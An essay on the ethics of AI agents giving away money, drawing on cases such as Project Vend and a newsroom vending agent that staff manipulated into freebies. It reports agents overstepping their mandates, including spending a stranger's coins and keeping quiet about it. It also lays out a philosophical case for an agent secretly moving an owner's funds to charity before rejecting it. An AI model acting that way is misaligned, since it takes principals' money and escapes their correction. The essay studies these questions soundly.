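There are few documented cases of agents giving on moral grounds, and agents have mostly given things away because customers asked. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic described how its model Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and was supposed to make a profit. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes, and it then let other customers pay less too. It also gave away some items, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense because nearly all the customers were staff, Claudius said it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

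Anthropic later added a second agent to manage the shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and free items by half, but the manager approved roughly eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Both agents ran on the same kind of model, so they probably shared some weaknesses.

The Wall Street Journal tried a similar machine in its newsroom in late 2025. One reporter sent more than 140 messages to persuade the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it made everything free. Staff also persuaded it to buy a PlayStation 5 for marketing, which it then gave away. Making everything free came closest to redistribution on principle, but the principle came from a customer who was testing the agent. Anthropic attributed the discounts in its own shop to having trained Claude to be helpful, which made the agent too willing to agree to requests.

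A better example of moral giving is *AI Village*, a public experiment by the group AI Digest. In 2025 the organisers asked four agents to choose a charity and raise as much as they could for it. The agents chose Helen Keller International, which protects children from blindness and malnutrition. Their fundraising led donors to give about $2,000 of their own money to it and another charity.

### Who is wronged, and who can undo it

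A permitted discount, a gift sent by mistake and a payment from a stranger's account give different people reason to complain:

| Transfer | Who is wronged | Who answers for it | Whether anyone can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gift within the mandate, such as a few tokens for a beggar | Normally nobody | The owner who allowed it | Usually only if the recipient agrees |
| A mistaken gift, such as the 52 million tokens | The owner | The owner, and sometimes the company that supplied the agent | Sometimes in law, but with difficulty once cryptocurrency has moved |
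| Taking from a third party, such as the test coins | The account holder | Whoever ran the agent | The company can replace the coins if it finds the holder |

The limits of an agent's mandate can be hard to state. Pash had told his agent both to make no mistakes and to do whatever it wanted. He watched it make small gifts and let them continue, so he had in effect approved those, but not giving away everything. Claudius could set prices, so a customer who accepted a discount was not stealing, even if Anthropic regretted the discount.

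Many legal systems let people recover money they paid by mistake, even if they were careless. In English law, a court can also cancel a gift if the giver's mistake was so serious that it would be unjust to let the recipient keep the gift. A man who asked for $320 and received tokens valued at nearly 1,400 times as much could hardly argue that the giver meant to send that amount. But it is less clear who made the mistake, because Pash did not know about the transfer until it was over.

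Singapore's Court of Appeal faced a related problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). After a fault on a trading platform, programs on both sides of the trades exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, and the platform reversed the trades. The court held that the platform had no right to reverse them. Since the programs had no beliefs, the judges asked what the programmer had known and intended when he wrote his program. This approach works for programs that follow fixed rules, but it gives little guidance about an agent whose creator told it to do whatever it liked.

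Even a favourable judgment might come too late. The OECD notes that blockchain transactions are irreversible, so no bank can recall them. Pash would have had to recover the proceeds from someone who sold the tokens within 15 minutes. A $500 limit per transfer would have prevented the loss much more cheaply.

Finder says users are responsible for their agents' mistakes. That is fair to Pash, an expert who chose the tool and decided how much freedom to give it. But he admits he understood how agents lose information when they restart and still missed the danger. An ordinary customer would have had little chance of spotting it. If a company sells such an agent to the public without a spending limit, it should bear at least part of the loss.

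No outside user could share the blame for the test coins, so OpenAI has to answer for its model. SiliconANGLE quotes a company statement about an earlier case, in which OpenAI's agents edited a wiki. The company said it had treated misalignment "largely as a research question" and reported it in research publications. That may be adequate for a failure inside a laboratory, but someone who has lost coins should not have to learn of it from a technical paper.

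### The argument for taking from the rich

Suppose an agent manages the accounts of Victor, who has $40 million. It could send $50,000, about 0.1% of his wealth, to a charity without his noticing. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, has estimated that some of the best can save a life for roughly $3,000 to $5,500, so the money would probably save at least nine people.

The philosopher Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) gives the classic argument for a duty to help. If you walk past a shallow pond where a child is drowning, you ought to wade in, even though it will ruin your clothes. Singer's principle is that we ought to prevent something bad when we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. He argues that it makes no difference how far away the person is, or whether other people could also help. If he is right, Victor ought to give away the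 $50,000, and probably much more.

But this duty falls on Victor, since the agent has no money of its own to sacrifice. To justify the transfer, we also need an argument that someone else may make him do his duty. Peter Unger offers one in *Living High and Letting Die* (1996), arguing that stealing can be good when it is necessary to reduce serious suffering. Suppose the only way to reach a drowning woman is to take a billionaire's yacht without permission and badly damage it. Most people would approve, though many would condemn taking the same amount from his account to save children abroad. Unger thinks we judge the cases differently mainly because the drowning woman's danger is more conspicuous, which is not a good moral reason.

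The idea that need can override ownership is much older than Unger. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas wrote that someone in urgent and obvious need may take what he needs from another person's property, and that a helper may take it for him. Hugo Grotius, a seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, thought that the people who first divided the world's goods must have meant to keep an exception for extreme need. Under his right of necessity, the person must first try every other way out, must not take from an owner in equal need, and should repay the owner when he can.

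Philosophers still defend versions of this right. Alejandra Mancilla argues in *The Right of Necessity* (2016) that it belongs to people in chronic poverty today, as well as to shipwrecked sailors and lost hikers. American courts have long accepted that a ship's captain may use a stranger's dock in a storm, but the ship's owners must pay for the damage.

Given these arguments, it is hard to dismiss the agent's transfer just because the money is Victor's. If nine people were drowning off his private beach, we would want a robot on the shore to use his boat to rescue them, even if he had not answered his phone.

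### Ownership, trust and the chance to ask

A follower of Nozick will say that Victor may keep what he justly acquired, whatever good it could do elsewhere. Others think ownership depends partly on law. In *The Myth of Ownership* (2002), Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel argue that people are not morally entitled to all of their pre-tax income, because taxes are part of the legal system that makes their property possible.

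That conclusion weakens Victor's complaint against a parliament that taxes him more, but it does little to justify the agent giving away his money. If the law determines how much of his income he may keep, he may keep this $50,000, because it is what remains after tax. People who think he should have paid more can ask parliament to raise the tax.

The agent also differs from the stranger who takes the yacht, because Victor trusted it with his accounts so that it could pay his bills. A human bookkeeper who secretly sent $50,000 of his money to a charity would be guilty of embezzlement, however good the charity was. Unger would reply that saving lives also takes priority over keeping promises, and he is right about some cases. If Victor collapses, for example, the agent should pay for an ambulance without waiting for his approval.

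With a charitable gift, however, the agent can ask Victor, explain what the money would do, and wait for an answer. The delay is unlikely to matter to a programme that hands out mosquito nets all year, so the agent has not met Grotius's condition of trying everything else first. If Victor says no, it can make the argument again. If it then took the money, it would be either hiding the payment from him or openly disobeying him, and if it hid the payment, he could not correct a mistake.

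The right of necessity is also easier to limit in a storm, which ends, than in a world where people are always dying of preventable diseases. In 1971 the English judge Lord Denning rejected a plea of necessity by homeless families who had occupied empty houses, warning that necessity "would open a door which no man could shut". Mancilla could fairly answer that the right should apply as long as people lack what they need to survive. But if the agent may take $50,000 today, it needs a rule for how much to take tomorrow, from whom and for which cause. Governments normally settle such questions through taxes and budgets.

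### The same decision in thousands of accounts

A bookkeeper who acts on Unger's argument steals from one employer, but copies of the same AI agent might manage 100,000 accounts. If they took $5,000 from each account, they would redistribute $500 million, nearly fifteen times what Togo's emergency programme paid out.

Even if the agent were right that 95 per cent of the owners would not miss the money, the other 5,000 would lose $25 million that they might have set aside for wages or an operation. If the agent also misjudged a charity, all the copies might send money there. Anyone who found a story that persuaded one copy could try it on the rest. The Journal's reporter needed 140 messages to get free snacks, and people would work much harder for a share of $500 million.

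Defenders of such agents can reply that a company could test the agent on invented owners, much as an agency can test benefits software on invented claimants, and fix every copy at once. But a company that did this and released the agent would know that the agent was going to take customers' money. The company would then be the one deciding to take it, and would have no more right to do so than a bank whose directors agreed with Unger.

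Voters could not remove the agent as they could a parliament that taxed the rich to raise $500 million. Victor could cancel his subscription once he found out, but a village that the agent passed over would have no way to ask why. Estlund's objection applies here too, because knowing how to save lives does not give the agent authority over Victor's money.

These arguments don't prove that wronging Victor is worse than nine deaths. Taken alone, a secret transfer that really saved nine people might do more good than harm, and anyone who thinks consequences can outweigh rights should admit it. But developers have to choose how an agent will behave in every account, including those where it has misjudged the owner or believed a liar. They can therefore agree with Unger about the yacht and still train the agent to ask the owner before transferring money.

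### When the owner says yes

Now suppose Victor agrees, and tells the agent to give one per cent of his wealth, or $400,000, to charities of its choice. Nobody has stolen anything, but some political theorists would still object to the power such gifts create.

In *Just Giving* (2018), Rob Reich argues that large-scale philanthropy deserves scrutiny as well as gratitude because it is an exercise of power. A wealthy foundation can change how a city's schools work, but residents can't remove its trustees and may know little about how they decide. The public often helps pay for this. If Victor's country cuts his tax by 35 per cent of what he gives to charity, his $400,000 donation costs the treasury $140,000, which goes to causes he chose without voters' approval.

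Emma Saunders-Hastings examines how gifts affect relations between people in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022). She argues that even generous and effective donors can treat others as subordinates when they settle questions that citizens should decide together, or attach conditions because they think recipients will choose badly. Lobstar Wilde was a crude example, since people had to endure public ridicule to get the tokens.

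Defenders of philanthropy answer that governments neglect unpopular causes and that private donors can help immediately. Reich partly agrees. He thinks foundations can be valuable because they can fund long experiments that neither politicians nor companies would risk, and because many donors with different views support a wider range of projects than one government would.

That second benefit depends on the donors making different choices. If 100,000 people each gave $1,000 a year through agents built on the same model, and the model ranked charities the same way for all of them, one ranking would direct $100 million a year. A small change in the model's training could then ruin a charity even if no donor had changed her mind. The donors would have authorised the use of their own money without authorising the developer to set priorities for the whole sum. An agent could reduce this problem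 by asking Victor which causes he cares about and showing him several good options. The developer could also publish how much money its agents had sent to each charity.

### What the developers tell their models

In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model to stay within what its principals, meaning Anthropic and the businesses and people who use Claude, have authorised. Claude can object to an instruction or refuse it, but should avoid drastic action of its own. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the version of 27 October, ranks instructions in a chain of command, with OpenAI's own rules first, then those of the developers who build on the model, then the user's. The model may not adopt other goals, and OpenAI specifically rules out enforcing morality through vigilantism.

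Under either document, Victor's agent could suggest the donation but not make it secretly. Anthropic gives more of the reasons, noting that Claude often lacks context, that someone may be trying to deceive it, and that it can repeat an error across many conversations. These practical objections to acting alone would weaken if models became more reliable and people could verify that. Anthropic says it expects to give Claude more independence as trust grows.

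Anthropic also tells Claude how to judge whether someone is using or gaining power legitimately. Claude should consider whether the process is widely recognised as fair, whether the power remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether its holder acts openly. An agent that secretly moved $500 million would fail all three criteria. Anthropic adds that Claude should refuse to help anyone, even Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. OpenAI says that people should remain in control of AI and that its models must not be used to erode participation in civic life, but it offers no comparable general test of legitimacy.

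Publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that even its released models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face*, an essay on a different incident, points out that the company has never said the document governs every model it runs internally. Spending a stranger's coins and keeping quiet about it plainly violates the Model Spec, but OpenAI could say it wrote the document for other models.

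*V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents* makes a related complaint from a safety engineering perspective. When a safety-critical system fails, engineers normally trace the failure to the requirement it broke and ask why their tests missed it. OpenAI's public report on some earlier incidents never mentioned the Model Spec, although a model had taken an action that, under the Spec, it should have checked with the user first. If the company does not use its own rules to investigate failures, outsiders have less reason to rely on those rules.

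A deeper criticism is that a company document cannot give an agent public authority, even if the agent obeys it perfectly. In *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), Abiri argues that a constitution written by a private company has no political community behind it. The people subject to the system did not write its principles, even if they might approve of them. The word "constitution" may obscure this because it suggests a founding act by citizens.

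Anthropic anticipates part of the objection. It says it has the final word on Claude's oversight because current laws and norms make it responsible for the model, not because it is especially wise. Its defenders can add that most of the relevant rules are prohibitions, which don't need a vote of the people they protect, just as a shop can forbid its staff to steal from customers without asking the customers to vote on it.

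That is a good reply about restraint, but it is less persuasive when a developer's choices determine which charities an agent recommends to millions of people, or how it weighs a customer's wishes against a stranger's interests. The companies have consulted the public on some questions. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a model, and in 2025 OpenAI compared its Model Spec with the views of about 1,000 people from several countries. These consultations can reveal what a company has overlooked, but the companies chose the questions and the participants, and were free to ignore the answers.
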